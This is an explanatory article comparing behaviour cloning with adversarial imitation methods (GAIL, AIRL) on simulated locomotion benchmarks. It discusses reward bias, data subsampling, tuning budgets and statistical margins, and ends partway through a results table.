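# Cases in which well-tuned behaviour cloning matches adversarial inverse reinforcement learning

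## What are behaviour cloning and adversarial imitation, and what counts as a match?

Imitation learning is the branch of machine learning in which a system learns a skill from recordings of an agent that already has it, such as another computer program or a person steering a robot arm. The recordings replace the hand-written reward that a learning system would otherwise need. *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis, 2025), a survey, divides methods for recordings that include the demonstrator's actions into two main families. The older family, behaviour cloning (BC), fits a model that predicts the demonstrator's action from the situation. The other, adversarial imitation, began in 2016 with generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL). It trains a second model to tell the demonstrator's behaviour from the learner's, and the learner practises by trial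 and error until the two are hard to tell apart. Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL) followed in 2017 and added a way to extract a reusable reward.

The first papers on adversarial imitation reported large gains over BC. Several later comparisons found that carefully tuned BC matched or outperformed the adversarial methods. Much of the disagreement depends on which loss the BC baseline minimised, which of several rewards the method called "GAIL" used, and how many practice steps the adversarial learner took. One-line descriptions of the methods leave out these details.

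### States, actions and returns

Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot in the physics simulator MuJoCo, has long served as a test for imitation methods. At each time step, the robot is in a state s, a list of 11 numbers for the height and tilt of its body, its joint angles and its speeds. It then takes an action a, which sets the torques of its three motors. A policy π(a | s) gives the probability of each possible action in a given state. In all the work discussed here, the policy is a neural network with adjustable parameters θ. An episode ends when the robot falls over or after 1,000 steps.

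The simulator gives a reward after every step. In Hopper, the reward is mostly forward speed plus a fixed bonus for staying upright. The return is the sum of the rewards over an episode. During training, researchers usually discount later rewards by a factor γ just below 1, which makes the return r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, but they mostly report the undiscounted sum.

A demonstration is one recorded trajectory, the sequence of states the demonstrator passed through and the actions it took. For Hopper, the demonstrator is normally a policy that the experimenters trained by reinforcement learning, meaning trial and error on the true reward. The imitator gets only the states and actions, and the experimenters use the true reward to score it.

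Raw returns are hard to compare across tasks, since 3,000 is excellent on Hopper and mediocre on a faster robot. Most papers therefore report a normalised score:

normalised score = (return − random policy's return) / (demonstrator's return − random policy's return)

A random policy scores 0 and the demonstrator scores 1. An imitator that outperforms the demonstrator scores above 1.

### Behaviour cloning

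Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026), in *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, a robotics textbook, set BC out in four steps: collect demonstrations, choose a model for the policy, choose a loss that measures how far the model's actions are from the demonstrator's, and minimise the loss over the data. For a policy that outputs probabilities the standard loss is cross-entropy, the average negative log-probability that the policy gives to what the demonstrator did. With N recorded pairs it reads

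L(θ) = −(1/N) Σᵢ ln πθ(aᵢ | sᵢ)

A pair adds 0.22 to the sum if the policy gave the demonstrator's action a probability of 0.8, and 2.30 if the probability was 0.1. Papers also call this quantity log loss or negative log-likelihood.

Robot torques are continuous, and there many baselines minimise the mean squared error between the predicted and the recorded action instead. Under one common assumption this is the same objective. Suppose the policy is a Gaussian: the network outputs a mean action μθ(s), and the executed action is that mean plus random noise with standard deviation σ in each of its d components. The negative log-probability (strictly, log-density) of the demonstrator's action is then

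−ln πθ(a | s) = ‖a − μθ(s)‖² / (2σ²) + (d/2) ln(2πσ²)

where the π inside the last logarithm is the number 3.14. If σ is fixed, the last term is the same for every θ, and the factor 1/(2σ²) only rescales the squared error. The same θ minimises both. An error of 0.2 in one torque costs 2.0 above the minimum when σ is 0.1 and only 0.08 when σ is 0.5, but two policies keep their order either way. What the rescaling does change is the weight of the loss against any penalty on the network's size, and, with some optimisers, the effective learning rate. Both of those are things one would tune.

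Maximum likelihood and squared error stop being equivalent once the network also outputs σ. The likelihood then penalises an error less in states where σ is larger, whereas squared error weights errors equally in every state. It is therefore worth checking whether a "maximum likelihood" baseline and a "squared error" baseline are the same. *A Pragmatic Look at Deep Imitation Learning* (Arulkumaran and Lillrank, 2023) writes the BC objective with a general loss and gives the negative log-likelihood as one choice. *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?* (Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues, 2021) uses squared error when it pretrains adversarial learners with BC. Squared error, like the fixed Gaussian, also has the known weakness of averaging over different actions. If a demonstrator passes an obstacle on the left half the time and on the right half the time, the best mean action is straight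 ahead, into the obstacle.

### The adversarial loop

The second model in adversarial imitation is the discriminator. It takes a state-action pair and outputs D(s, a), defined here as the estimated probability that the pair came from the demonstrator. Orsini and colleagues describe training as starting from a random policy and repeating three steps.

1. The current policy runs in the environment, and the program stores the states and actions that result.
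2. The discriminator trains on a batch of the demonstrator's pairs and a batch of the learner's. Its loss is −ln D on the demonstrator's pairs and −ln(1 − D) on the learner's. This is a cross-entropy too, though over the origin of a pair, where BC's is over the choice of action.
3. The program computes a reward for each of the learner's pairs from D, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy so as to raise the total.

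The original algorithm in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Ho and Ermon, 2016) uses fresh experience from the current policy in each round, then discards it. Most later versions keep old experience in a buffer and reuse it, so they need far fewer environment steps.

What the loop aims at is a match between two occupancy measures. The occupancy measure ρ(s, a) of a policy is how often the policy visits each state-action pair, with later steps discounted. If the discriminator trains on equal numbers of pairs from both sides and has no limits on its accuracy, its best output is

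D(s, a) = ρ_demonstrator(s, a) / (ρ_demonstrator(s, a) + ρ_learner(s, a))

The discriminator's output D is 0.5 where the learner goes as often as the demonstrator, and 1 where only the demonstrator goes. Ho and Ermon rely on an older theorem that each occupancy measure belongs to exactly one policy, so a learner that matched the demonstrator's measure everywhere would have recovered the demonstrator's policy. A handful of recorded trajectories doesn't give the true measure, so the discriminator has to generalise from samples.

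Papers differ in how they label D, which makes their reward formulas easy to misread. Ho and Ermon define D as the probability that the pair came from the learner, and have the policy minimise the cost ln D. In the convention used here, that is a reward of −ln(1 − D). *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) copies Ho and Ermon's training objective, with D high for the learner, but then gives the reward as if D were high for the demonstrator. *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fu, Luo and Levine, 2017), which introduced AIRL, gives the reward with one sign in its background section and the opposite sign in its algorithm. Arulkumaran and Lillrank list ln D as GAIL's reward, which is different again. Someone who copies a formula without checking the labels can end up training a policy to be as unlike the demonstrator as possible.

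### The two rewards, and the bias towards survival

The GAIL reward for a step is −ln(1 − D), and the AIRL reward is ln D − ln(1 − D). Both rise as the learner's behaviour looks more like the demonstrator's. They are nearly equal when D is high but differ when D is low, as the table shows for three values of D. The last column gives ln D for comparison.

| D | GAIL: −ln(1 − D) | AIRL: ln D − ln(1 − D) | ln D |
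|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2.30 | 2.20 | −0.11 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0 | −0.69 |
| 0.1 | 0.11 | −2.20 | −2.30 |

The GAIL reward is always positive, and an episode that has ended earns nothing more, so the learner gains by staying alive whether or not it imitates the demonstrator. Suppose Hopper moves so unlike the demonstrator that D is 0.1 at every step. Staying up for 1,000 steps earns about 105, while falling after 100 steps earns about 10.5. Under the AIRL reward, the same two episodes earn about −2,200 and −220, so the learner does better to fall over at once. Kostrikov and colleagues point out that AIRL learners are prone to this early in training, when a clumsy policy is easy to tell apart from the demonstrator and nearly all its rewards are negative.

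They also measured the effect of survival bias alone. On Hopper, they froze an untrained discriminator at D = 0.5 for every pair, so that each step earned the same reward whatever the robot did. Without demonstrations, the policy reached a return of around 1,000, about a third of the demonstrator's, and beat BC in that comparison. On a task that itself rewards staying upright, some of an adversarial method's lead over BC may therefore come from the sign of its reward rather than from the demonstrations.

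The bias does harm on tasks where speed matters. Kostrikov and colleagues give a toy case with two states and a goal. The demonstrator goes from state 1 to state 2 and then to the goal, while another policy goes from state 1 to state 2, back to state 1, to state 2 again, and then to the goal. An ideal discriminator comparing the two policies outputs 0.5 for the move from 1 to 2, 2/3 for the move to the goal, and 0 for the step back, which the demonstrator never takes. The GAIL rewards are therefore 0.69, 1.10 and 0. With γ = 0.99, the demonstrator's route earns 0.69 + 0.99 × 1.10 = 1.78 and the detour earns 2.44, so the reward favours the detour. In their experiments with a simulated robot arm, a learner on this reward completely failed to recover the demonstrator's behaviour, even from 600 full demonstrations.

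Their remedy is to add an "absorbing" state, which the robot enters when an episode ends and never leaves. The program marks this state with an extra input, and the discriminator assigns it a reward like any other. If demonstrators seldom fall, the discriminator gives little reward for being in the fallen state because it looks unlike their behaviour. Orsini and colleagues later tested the effect on five tasks whose episodes vary in length. Without absorbing states, the always-positive GAIL reward did much better than its rivals, but adding them removed that advantage. They think the bias had been responsible for much of the learning.

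### AIRL's shaping term

A fully trained GAIL discriminator outputs 0.5 everywhere, because by then the learner and the demonstrator are indistinguishable. That is fine for imitation but leaves nothing to reuse. Fu and colleagues wanted a reward that one could carry to a changed environment and train on afresh, so they gave the discriminator a fixed form:

D = exp(f) / (exp(f) + π(a | s)), with f = g(s, a) + γh(s′) − h(s)

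Here π(a | s) is the learner's current probability for the action, s′ is the next state, and g and h are neural networks. Dividing D by 1 − D gives exp(f)/π(a | s), so the AIRL reward equals f − ln π(a | s). When D settles at 0.5, f still varies from pair to pair and retains the information.

The part γh(s′) − h(s), called the shaping term, addresses an ambiguity that Andrew Ng and colleagues described in 1999. Adding γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to any reward, for any function Φ of the state, leaves the best policy unchanged. Over an episode, the added terms cancel except for one from the start, which no policy can influence, and one from the end, which discounting shrinks towards zero. Demonstrations alone therefore cannot show which of these rewards the demonstrator was following.

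Which reward the algorithm picks matters only when the environment changes. For example, a robot might learn to reward pushing left because pushing left used to move it nearer to its charger. If the motor's wiring is reversed, the learned reward still favours pushing left, even though this now moves the robot away. Fu and colleagues added h to capture this kind of by-product and keep it out of g. They prove that g recovers the true reward up to a constant if both g and the true reward depend only on the state and the environment is deterministic.

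None of this is meant to raise the score on the original task. Fu and colleagues themselves found that AIRL performed about as well as GAIL when no transfer was involved. Orsini and colleagues found that the shaping term made little difference and that the ln π(a | s) part hurt performance considerably, mainly because it worked badly with an algorithm that reuses old experience. As a result, "AIRL" in later comparisons can mean the whole construction or only the reward ln D − ln(1 − D). Arulkumaran and Lillrank offer AIRL's reward, its shaping term and its ln π part as optional settings of the method they call GAIL, so a result that favours BC over their GAIL also partly favours it over AIRL.

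### Data, environment steps and compounding error

BC needs only a file of demonstrations and never runs the robot during training. In Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis's table of methods, all the BC papers with a stated setup are offline, while all but one of the adversarial papers are online, meaning that the learner interacts with an environment as it trains.

According to Kostrikov and colleagues, GAIL can learn most MuJoCo tasks from as few as 200 state-action pairs, but may need up to 25 million environment steps to do so. That is 25,000 Hopper episodes of maximum length. Ho and Ermon acknowledged in 2016 that GAIL used about as many steps as it had taken to train the demonstrator on the true reward. Reusing old experience cut the number of steps by a factor of about ten on average in Kostrikov and colleagues' tests, and Arulkumaran and Lillrank gave every method except BC one million steps.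 This much interaction is practical in a simulator but may be impossible on a physical robot or in a car.

Ho and Ermon expected that initialising the policy with behaviour cloning would make training much faster. Orsini and colleagues tried this and found very little gain in most environments. The cloned policy got worse soon after adversarial training began, because the updates came from a discriminator and a value estimate that were still random.

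Environment steps help protect an adversarial learner against compounding error. BC learns from states that the demonstrator visited. Once the robot acts on its own, a small mistake takes it to a slightly unfamiliar state, where another mistake is more likely, and the errors can build until it reaches states that the demonstrations do not cover at all. An adversarial learner encounters its own off-course states during training. D is low in those states because they look unlike the demonstrator's, so reinforcement learning can find actions that lead back.

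A rough calculation shows how bad this might get. Suppose a cloned policy errs with probability ε at each step, that after its first error it never recovers, and that every step from then on costs one point. An error at step t of an episode of T steps costs the T − t + 1 steps that remain. Adding up over all steps gives an expected loss of at most

ε × (T + (T − 1) + … + 1) = εT(T + 1)/2

which grows with the square of the episode length. Put ε at one in 10,000. An episode of 100 steps loses about half a point, and one of 1,000 steps loses about 50, a hundred times as much for ten times the length. If the policy recovered straight after each error, the losses would be 0.01 and 0.1. The quadratic figure is a worst case, then, and how near a real task comes to it depends on how forgiving the task is. A hopping robot that stumbles may fall and forfeit the rest of the episode; an arm that reaches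 slightly wide can often just correct. Formal bounds on BC's error refine this argument and bring in the amount of data.

### What counts as a match

BC "matches" an adversarial method when its score is within some margin of the other's and both learn from the same demonstrations. The claim means little unless we know the demonstrations, the tuning budget, the interaction allowed with the environment and the margin.

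Papers that report the same number of trajectories may have used different amounts and kinds of demonstration data. Many papers subsample, keeping only every twentieth state-action pair to make the task harder. Orsini and colleagues subsampled 11 trajectories this way, which leaves 550 of 11,000 pairs if each trajectory ran for 1,000 steps. Arulkumaran and Lillrank did not subsample, so five of their full-length trajectories contain about nine times as many pairs as those 11. The source of the demonstrations also matters, because a trained policy acts far more consistently than a person does.

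The tuning budget is the number of hyperparameter combinations (values for learning rate, network size and so on) that a method may try before its final evaluation. Arulkumaran and Lillrank allowed each method 30 trials at each dataset size. Orsini and colleagues instead sampled combinations at random and reported the 95th percentile of the scores. That corresponds to a budget of about 13 trials, because the chance that 13 random combinations all score below the 95th percentile is 0.95¹³, or roughly a half. Even equal budgets are not perfectly fair, because 30 trials cover a method with a few hyperparameters far better than one with eighteen.

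BC uses no environment interaction in training, so the two methods can never be matched on it, but a paper can state how many steps the adversarial method took. A tie is weaker evidence for BC if the adversarial method stopped at 100,000 steps, well before it had finished learning, than if it ran to convergence.

That leaves the margin. The usual shortcut, declaring a tie if the two confidence intervals overlap, does not work, and two of Arulkumaran and Lillrank's results show why. Both come from their largest dataset, which has 25 trajectories, and both use 95% intervals over ten training runs.

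| Task | BC | GAIL | Intervals overlap? | Difference, as share of GAIL's return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,272 ± 369 | 3,468 ± 299 | Yes | 5.6% |
| Walker2D (two-legged) | 4,956 ± 21 | 5,056 ± 64 | No | 2.0% |

On Hopper the intervals overlap widely because both are wide. If the two sets of runs are independent and the errors roughly normal, the uncertainty of the difference is the square root of 369² + 299², or 475. GAIL's lead is then 196 ± 475, so the true difference could be anywhere from BC ahead by 8% to GAIL ahead by 19%. On Walker2D the intervals do not overlap, so GAIL is very probably better, but its lead is 100 ± 68, at most about 3.3%. With a margin of 5% fixed beforehand, Walker2D would count as a match and Hopper would be undecided, whereas overlap alone would suggest that only Hopper is a match.

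The sounder test is whether the whole interval for the *difference* fits inside the margin. That interval still reflects only the variation in what the experimenters repeated. Arulkumaran and Lillrank ran the chosen settings with ten random seeds, so their intervals don't show how much the result might change with a second search for settings or different demonstrations.

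## Why did the first experiments put adversarial imitation far ahead?

In the experiments that established GAIL, every method had very little recorded data, but GAIL also practised at length in the simulator. On the four main running and hopping robots, Ho and Ermon used datasets of roughly 200 to 1,250 state-action pairs. BC learned only from these pairs, while GAIL also took 25 million steps in the simulator. The datasets were small partly by choice, because the experimenters had far longer recordings and kept only a fraction of each.

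### The 2016 experiments

Ho and Ermon chose nine simulated tasks. Three were classic control problems, which involved balancing a pole on a cart, swinging up a two-link pendulum, and driving an underpowered car up a hill. The other six ran in MuJoCo and were Reacher (a two-jointed arm that moves its tip to a target), Hopper, the two-legged Walker, HalfCheetah, the four-legged Ant, and Humanoid, whose state has 376 numbers. For each task they trained a demonstrator on the true reward and collected datasets of 1 to 10 trajectories on the classic tasks, 4 to 25 on most of the MuJoCo tasks, and 80 to 240 on Humanoid. Each trajectory contributed about 50 state-action pairs.

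Ho and Ermon fitted BC to 70% of the state-action pairs and stopped training when the error on the other 30% no longer fell. Every method used the same policy network, with two hidden layers of 100 units. They describe no search over learning rates or network sizes for BC and do not state which loss it minimised. With four trajectories, this split leaves about 140 pairs for training and 60 for deciding when to stop. On Hopper, the network has about 11,600 weights to fit to those 140 pairs.

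The table converts their returns to normalised scores.

| Robot | Method | 4 trajectories | 11 | 18 | 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | BC | 0.01 | 0.28 | 0.54 | 0.95 |
| | GAIL | 1.01 | 1.01 | 1.01 | 1.00 |
| HalfCheetah | BC | −0.04 | 0.19 | 0.63 | 0.84 |
| | GAIL | 1.01 | 0.96 | 1.06 | 1.08 |
| Walker | BC | 0.00 | 0.89 | 0.19 | 0.24 |
| | GAIL | 0.73 | 1.02 | 1.04 | 1.02 |
| Ant | BC | 0.39 | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.77 |
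| | GAIL | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.72 | 0.98 |

GAIL's lead was very large with four trajectories and mostly shrank as the number of trajectories grew. On Hopper, BC rose from the level of a random policy to within 0.05 of GAIL. Ho and Ermon wrote that BC reached satisfactory performance with enough data on all four of these robots. Humanoid was the exception. BC scored 0.13, 0.37 and 0.59 there with 80, 160 and 240 trajectories, while GAIL outscored the demonstrator every time, after 75 million practice steps.

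In the Walker row, BC scored 0.89 with 11 trajectories but 0.19 with 18, although more data from the same demonstrator should not lower the score. The result of each BC training run probably depended heavily on chance. On the classic tasks and Reacher, Ho and Ermon averaged over seven policies trained from different random starting weights. On the larger robots, they averaged over 50 episodes, apparently of a single policy, so those error ranges don't show how much the score might have changed with a second training run.

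Reviewers of Ho and Ermon's conference submission raised some of this. One complained that the evaluation became coarser as the tasks became more interesting, that the paper gave only a batch size for BC, and that nobody could reproduce the datasets from the description. Another thought the paper somewhat obscured how much interaction with the environment GAIL needed.

On Reacher, BC beat GAIL with four trajectories, scoring 0.82 while GAIL scored −0.61, worse than random. A bonus for varied actions raised GAIL's score to 0.28. With 18 trajectories, BC scored 0.98 and GAIL scored between 0.89 and 0.98, depending on the size of the bonus. A Reacher episode lasts only 50 steps in the standard version of the task, so trajectories of about 50 state-action pairs were probably complete episodes. The arm also cannot fall over, which limits the damage from a small mistake.

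The discriminator may not explain adversarial imitation's lead on Hopper. Ho and Ermon also ran an older method, feature expectation matching, which trains in the simulator for just as long but scores behaviour with a weighted sum of features instead of a neural network. On Hopper with four trajectories, it scored 1.00. Kostrikov and colleagues also trained a policy on Hopper with an untrained discriminator frozen at 0.5, and it reached a return of about 1,000, whereas BC's return from four trajectories in 2016 was 51. Practice in the simulator and a reward that favours staying upright may account for much of the gap on this robot. Neither explanation applies to Ant, where feature expectation matching did worse than random at every dataset size.

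### What subsampling takes away

Keeping 50 pairs from a 1,000-step trajectory means keeping one step in twenty. Kostrikov and colleagues, who copied the procedure to make the task harder, started at a random offset and kept every twentieth step. Eleven full-length trajectories yield 550 pairs. After the 70/30 split, BC trains on 385 of them, or 3.5% of the demonstrator's steps.

This hurts BC more than GAIL because BC learns correct actions only from the recorded pairs. In the states between them it has to extrapolate, and an error there can lead to further errors that compound. GAIL needs less from the same pairs, which train the discriminator to recognise roughly where the demonstrator goes and what it does there. The learner then learns by trial and error which torques keep it in that region.

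Subsampling also differs from having fewer trajectories. A set of 550 pairs could be every twentieth step of 11 runs or the first 550 steps of a single run. Neighbouring steps are nearly identical, so the second set covers far fewer situations. Suppose, for illustration, that the correlation between states is 0.9 for neighbouring steps and falls by the same factor with each further step. By a standard formula, n consecutive steps then give about as precise an estimate of the average state as n × (1 − 0.9)/(1 + 0.9), or n/19, independent ones.

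| Dataset | Pairs | Equivalent independent states |
|---|---|---|
| 11 whole runs | 11,000 | 579 |
| 11 runs, every twentieth step | 550 | 431 |
| First 550 steps of one run | 550 | 29 |

In the subsampled runs, the correlation between neighbouring pairs is 0.9²⁰, or 0.12, so each pair adds almost entirely new information. Subsampling the 11 runs loses a quarter of the coverage in this example, while cutting them down to about half of one run loses 95%. The exact numbers depend on the invented correlation, but subsampling should lose less than cutting in any task where the state changes gradually.

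BC also has to produce accurate actions, and a hopping robot's torques can change sharply within 20 steps, for instance when the foot hits the ground. Closely spaced pairs show when the demonstrator switches actions. Without them, a dataset can cover the right situations but have too little detail for BC to copy the timing.

### The dispute over the protocol

The argument for subsampling is that a benchmark cannot rank algorithms if they all do well on it. With whole trajectories, BC and GAIL might easily both have done well, since Kostrikov and colleagues remark that BC then "provides competitive results to GAIL". With four subsampled trajectories on Hopper, BC scored 0.01 and GAIL scored 1.01. Subsampling is a reasonable test if the aim is to find out which algorithm learns more from each labelled pair.

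Arulkumaran and Lillrank object that testing on subsampled data addresses a problem few practitioners have. The laborious part of imitation learning is collecting trajectories, because someone has to set up the robot and perform the task. Once a trajectory is recorded, discarding 19 of every 20 state-action pairs saves no effort. They recommend against subsampling, note that BC improves without it, and warn against comparing scores from subsampled data with those from whole trajectories. They also suspect that readers miss the subsampling when a paper describes it in an appendix.

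Their objection is convincing for anyone choosing a method to use on recordings they already have. It does not make the 2016 results wrong, but it does show that they are narrower than a statement such as "GAIL needs four trajectories where BC needs 25" suggests. Four subsampled trajectories contain 200 state-action pairs, while four full recorded runs of Hopper would contain up to 4,000.

Kostrikov and colleagues' remark about full trajectories is limited evidence, because they make it in passing and give no scores or dataset sizes. It still carries some weight, since they were promoting an adversarial method and had no reason to overstate BC's performance. But it cannot be true of every dataset size, because BC still did badly with five full trajectories in Arulkumaran and Lillrank's later equal-budget comparison.

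### Discriminator-Actor-Critic's two repairs

Kostrikov and colleagues kept the subsampled datasets and tried to fix GAIL itself. One fix was off-policy training, in which both the discriminator and the policy learn from a buffer of old experience. This technically changes the objective, because the buffer contains the behaviour of every earlier version of the policy, so the discriminator compares the demonstrator with a mixture of past policies instead of the current one. Correcting for this would require weighting each stored state-action pair by how much more often the current policy visits it than the buffer contains it. They left the weights out because the probabilities are hard to estimate and the weighted updates could be erratic, and found that the algorithm worked well without them.

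Two further details kept training stable. Whenever the program drew an old pair from the buffer, it recomputed the pair's reward with the latest discriminator. It also penalised the discriminator for changing its output too steeply between similar inputs, since a network trained repeatedly on the same 200 recorded pairs can memorise them. With four demonstrations and ten random seeds, the new method outscored GAIL on every task within one million steps.

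The other repair, the absorbing state, removes the incentive to fall over. Suppose the clumsy Hopper again has D = 0.1, so the AIRL reward is −2.20 per step, and rewards are discounted by 0.99. If the robot stays up, its total approaches −2.20/(1 − 0.99) = −220. If it falls after 100 steps and the episode simply ends, its total is about −140, so falling gives the higher total. If it instead enters an absorbing state where D is also 0.1, it continues to receive −2.20 per step, which adds the remaining 80 points of loss and makes both totals −220. Once training has lowered D in the absorbing state to 0.01, the reward there is −4.60 per step and the total for falling is about −308, so staying up is better.

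Both repairs made GAIL harder for BC to match. Arulkumaran and Lillrank included them in the version they tested, so BC had to perform better to match it than to match the 2016 algorithm trained for the same one million steps.

### What the AIRL paper tested

Because AIRL's purpose was a reusable reward, Fu and colleagues designed their main experiments to test transfer to a changed environment.

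In one of these, a point had to reach a goal in a small maze, going around a wall on the left during training and on the right at test time. In another, Ant learned to run on four legs, and then the experimenters shrank and disabled its two front legs. They trained a new policy in the damaged body, using the reward that AIRL had learned on the healthy Ant. The robot turned to face forwards and crawled on its hind legs, for a return of 130, compared with 316 when trained on the true reward. The policy that GAIL had learned on the healthy Ant did not move forward and scored −59. A cloned policy is also a fixed mapping from states to actions, so there is little reason to think it would have done better, although Fu and colleagues did not try one.

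On an ordinary imitation benchmark with 50 demonstrations on four tasks, Fu and colleagues found that AIRL and GAIL performed about equally. GAIL scored higher on Ant (1,359 against 1,239, with the demonstrator at 1,538) and AIRL scored higher on HalfCheetah (1,840 against 1,643). Fu and colleagues compared such benchmarks to "testing on the training set". They did not test BC, so the paper provides no evidence on whether AIRL imitates better than BC. A comparison with BC at 50 trajectories would have been interesting, since BC had already scored 0.77 on Ant and 0.84 on HalfCheetah with 25 subsampled trajectories in 2016.

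The portable version of AIRL, whose reward depends only on the state, imitates less well than the unrestricted version. On the ordinary benchmark, it scored 892 on HalfCheetah, less than half the unrestricted version's score.

### A later comparison with the same pattern

Jena, Liu and Sycara (2020), in *Augmenting GAIL with BC for sample efficient imitation learning*, compared BC with a version of GAIL that, like the original, discards old experience. They wanted to combine the speed of BC with GAIL's higher final score. BC was much faster, converging in about 20 passes over the data. As in 2016, BC trained on 70% of the pairs while GAIL used them all. The final returns of both methods, over three random seeds, convert to these normalised scores.

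| Task | BC | GAIL |
|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 0.10 | 1.01 |
| Walker2D | 0.12 | 1.03 |
| Reacher | 0.38 | 0.96 |
| Hopper | 0.49 | 0.84 |
| Ant | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| Car Racing (from images) | 0.94 | 0.61 |

GAIL ended higher on four of the five MuJoCo tasks, three of them by a very wide margin. BC's small lead on Ant is not meaningful, because the returns of both methods varied by more than 1,100 points around averages of 2,967 and 2,733. The Reacher result is hard to reconcile with the 2016 results, in which BC scored at least 0.82 on that task under the same 70/30 rule. BC's score evidently depends a lot on who implements it and which demonstrations it is trained on.

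Jena and colleagues also repeated the test with an untrained discriminator on their other robots, and the survival bonus raised the task score only on Hopper. Reward bias may therefore explain part of GAIL's early lead on Hopper, but the gaps on HalfCheetah and Walker2D need another explanation.

Starting GAIL from a cloned policy, as Ho and Ermon had proposed, worked poorly here too. On Hopper, it finished no better than a random policy. Training on both objectives at once worked, with the weight on BC's loss starting near 1 and halving every ten iterations. This reached 0.97 on Ant, well above either method alone.

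In Car Racing, by contrast, BC outperforms GAIL. The learner sees the track from above in four successive images and trains on 20 recorded drives. Jena and colleagues think BC does well because most of the track can be driven by reacting to what is in view, with little need to plan ahead. GAIL has to learn to interpret images using a noisy, changing reward.

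## What happens on simulated locomotion when every method gets the same tuning budget?

Ho and Ermon described no search over settings for BC in 2016, so their results cannot show how well-tuned BC would have performed. Arulkumaran and Lillrank tried to settle this by giving every method the same number of hyperparameter trials. They released the comparison under one title as a 2021 preprint and a 2023 conference paper, with conflicting results. In the preprint, BC outscored GAIL and AIRL on three of four simulated robots, and the main advice was to consider non-adversarial methods. In the conference paper, GAIL scored higher than BC on all four robots at every dataset size. Citations of this title as evidence for BC should therefore specify the version.

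### The 2021 preprint

For the preprint, Arulkumaran and Lillrank used versions of Ant, HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2D built in PyBullet, a free physics simulator whose scores are not comparable with MuJoCo's. The demonstrations came from a public collection with a million state-action pairs per robot, recorded from a reinforcement learning agent that was still in training. This data, labelled "medium", was the best available in the collection.

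They kept every twentieth state-action pair, as Ho and Ermon had done in 2016. They mention no other reduction in the data, so BC would have had about 50,000 pairs per robot, at least 40 times as many as in Ho and Ermon's experiments.

The methods that practise in the simulator all used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that learns from the current policy's experience and then discards that experience. Each method got 20 tuning trials per robot, and an automatic search chose each new setting based on earlier results. The table gives the average return and standard deviation over five training runs with each method's best setting. It also gives the average return of the demonstrations and of PPO trained on the true reward.

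| Robot | Demonstrations | PPO, true reward | BC | GAIL | AIRL | GMMIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 571 | 936 | 629 ± 19 | 421 ± 183 | 270 ± 59 | 591 ± 80 |
| HalfCheetah | 787 | 1,299 | 509 ± 186 | −863 ± 638 | 24 ± 511 | 226 ± 546 |
| Hopper | 1,078 | 1,114 | 1,006 ± 12 | 13 ± 1 | 445 ± 205 | 1,193 ± 68 |
| Walker2D | 1,107 | 536 | 220 ± 24 | 281 ± 211 | 322 ± 211 | 645 ± 67 |

GMMIL (generative moment matching imitation learning) doesn't train a discriminator. Its reward for a state-action pair is the pair's average similarity to the demonstrator's pairs minus its average similarity to the learner's own. Arulkumaran and Lillrank judged GMMIL the best method overall, so its results supported their advice to look beyond adversarial training at least as much as BC's did. They described BC as competitive on the robots with fewer state variables, but this fits the table poorly. BC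 had the best score of any method on Ant, which has the most state variables, and the worst on Walker2D.

With only five runs per method, several gaps are uncertain. As rough 95% intervals, BC's lead is 208 ± 230 over GAIL on Ant and 485 ± 625 over AIRL on HalfCheetah. BC is clearly ahead of both adversarial methods only on Hopper. On Walker2D, neither adversarial method is clearly ahead of BC.

The PPO column helps explain why the adversarial methods did badly. On Walker2D, PPO reached less than half the demonstrations' return even when it trained on the true reward, so no imitation method built on it could be expected to match the demonstrator there. Arulkumaran and Lillrank concluded that imitation needs a strong underlying reinforcement learning algorithm. On Hopper, however, PPO scored 1,114 with the true reward and 1,193 with GMMIL's reward, while GAIL scored 13. PPO could evidently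 learn to hop, so the problem was the reward from GAIL's discriminator.

Two of their design choices may explain GAIL's score of 13 on Hopper. They gave GAIL the AIRL reward, and they left out the absorbing state, arguing that it matters mainly for tasks such as reaching a target. Together, these choices bring back the incentive to fall over immediately that Kostrikov and colleagues described in 2018. GAIL's Hopper score barely varied across the five runs, as one would expect if every run had learned to fall. This explanation is an inference, because they do not report episode lengths. It also cannot explain the HalfCheetah result, since an episode there normally runs to full length whatever the robot does.

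If the diagnosis is right, an equal tuning budget could not have fixed GAIL. The search covered settings such as the learning rate and the number of passes over the data, none of which could have restored the absorbing state.

The tuning budget was also equal only in the number of trials, not in computing time. On Hopper, BC trained in 18 seconds, while GAIL took 2,653 seconds for a million steps. At those speeds, 20 trials take six minutes for BC and nearly 15 hours for GAIL. If each method had been given 15 hours of computing, BC could have tried almost 3,000 settings.

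### The 2023 version

For the conference paper, Arulkumaran and Lillrank changed nearly all of their experimental setup. They moved to MuJoCo and took their demonstrations from the "expert" data in D4RL, a widely used public collection. They stopped subsampling and gave each method 5, 10 or 25 whole trajectories. They also replaced PPO with soft actor-critic (SAC), which stores old experience in a buffer and reuses it, and added the absorbing state.

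The tuning search treated AIRL's components as options within GAIL, so AIRL no longer appeared as a separate method. The search covered three rewards (GAIL's, AIRL's and a third), three discriminator losses, and several kinds of regularization to keep the discriminator from overfitting. It could also switch AIRL's shaping term and its ln π(a | s) term on or off.

Each method got 30 tuning trials at each dataset size, and its best setting was then run with ten random seeds. Every method except BC interacted with the simulator for a million steps. The table gives returns with 95% intervals.

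| Trajectories | Method | Ant | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | BC | 588 ± 256 | 52 ± 154 | 701 ± 135 | 909 ± 558 |
| | GAIL | 5,439 ± 254 | 11,239 ± 218 | 3,518 ± 178 | 5,110 ± 67 |
| 10 | BC | 2,179 ± 311 | 184 ± 176 | 1,139 ± 559 | 4,688 ± 380 |
| | GAIL | 5,368 ± 54 | 11,571 ± 154 | 3,581 ± 86 | 5,042 ± 52 |
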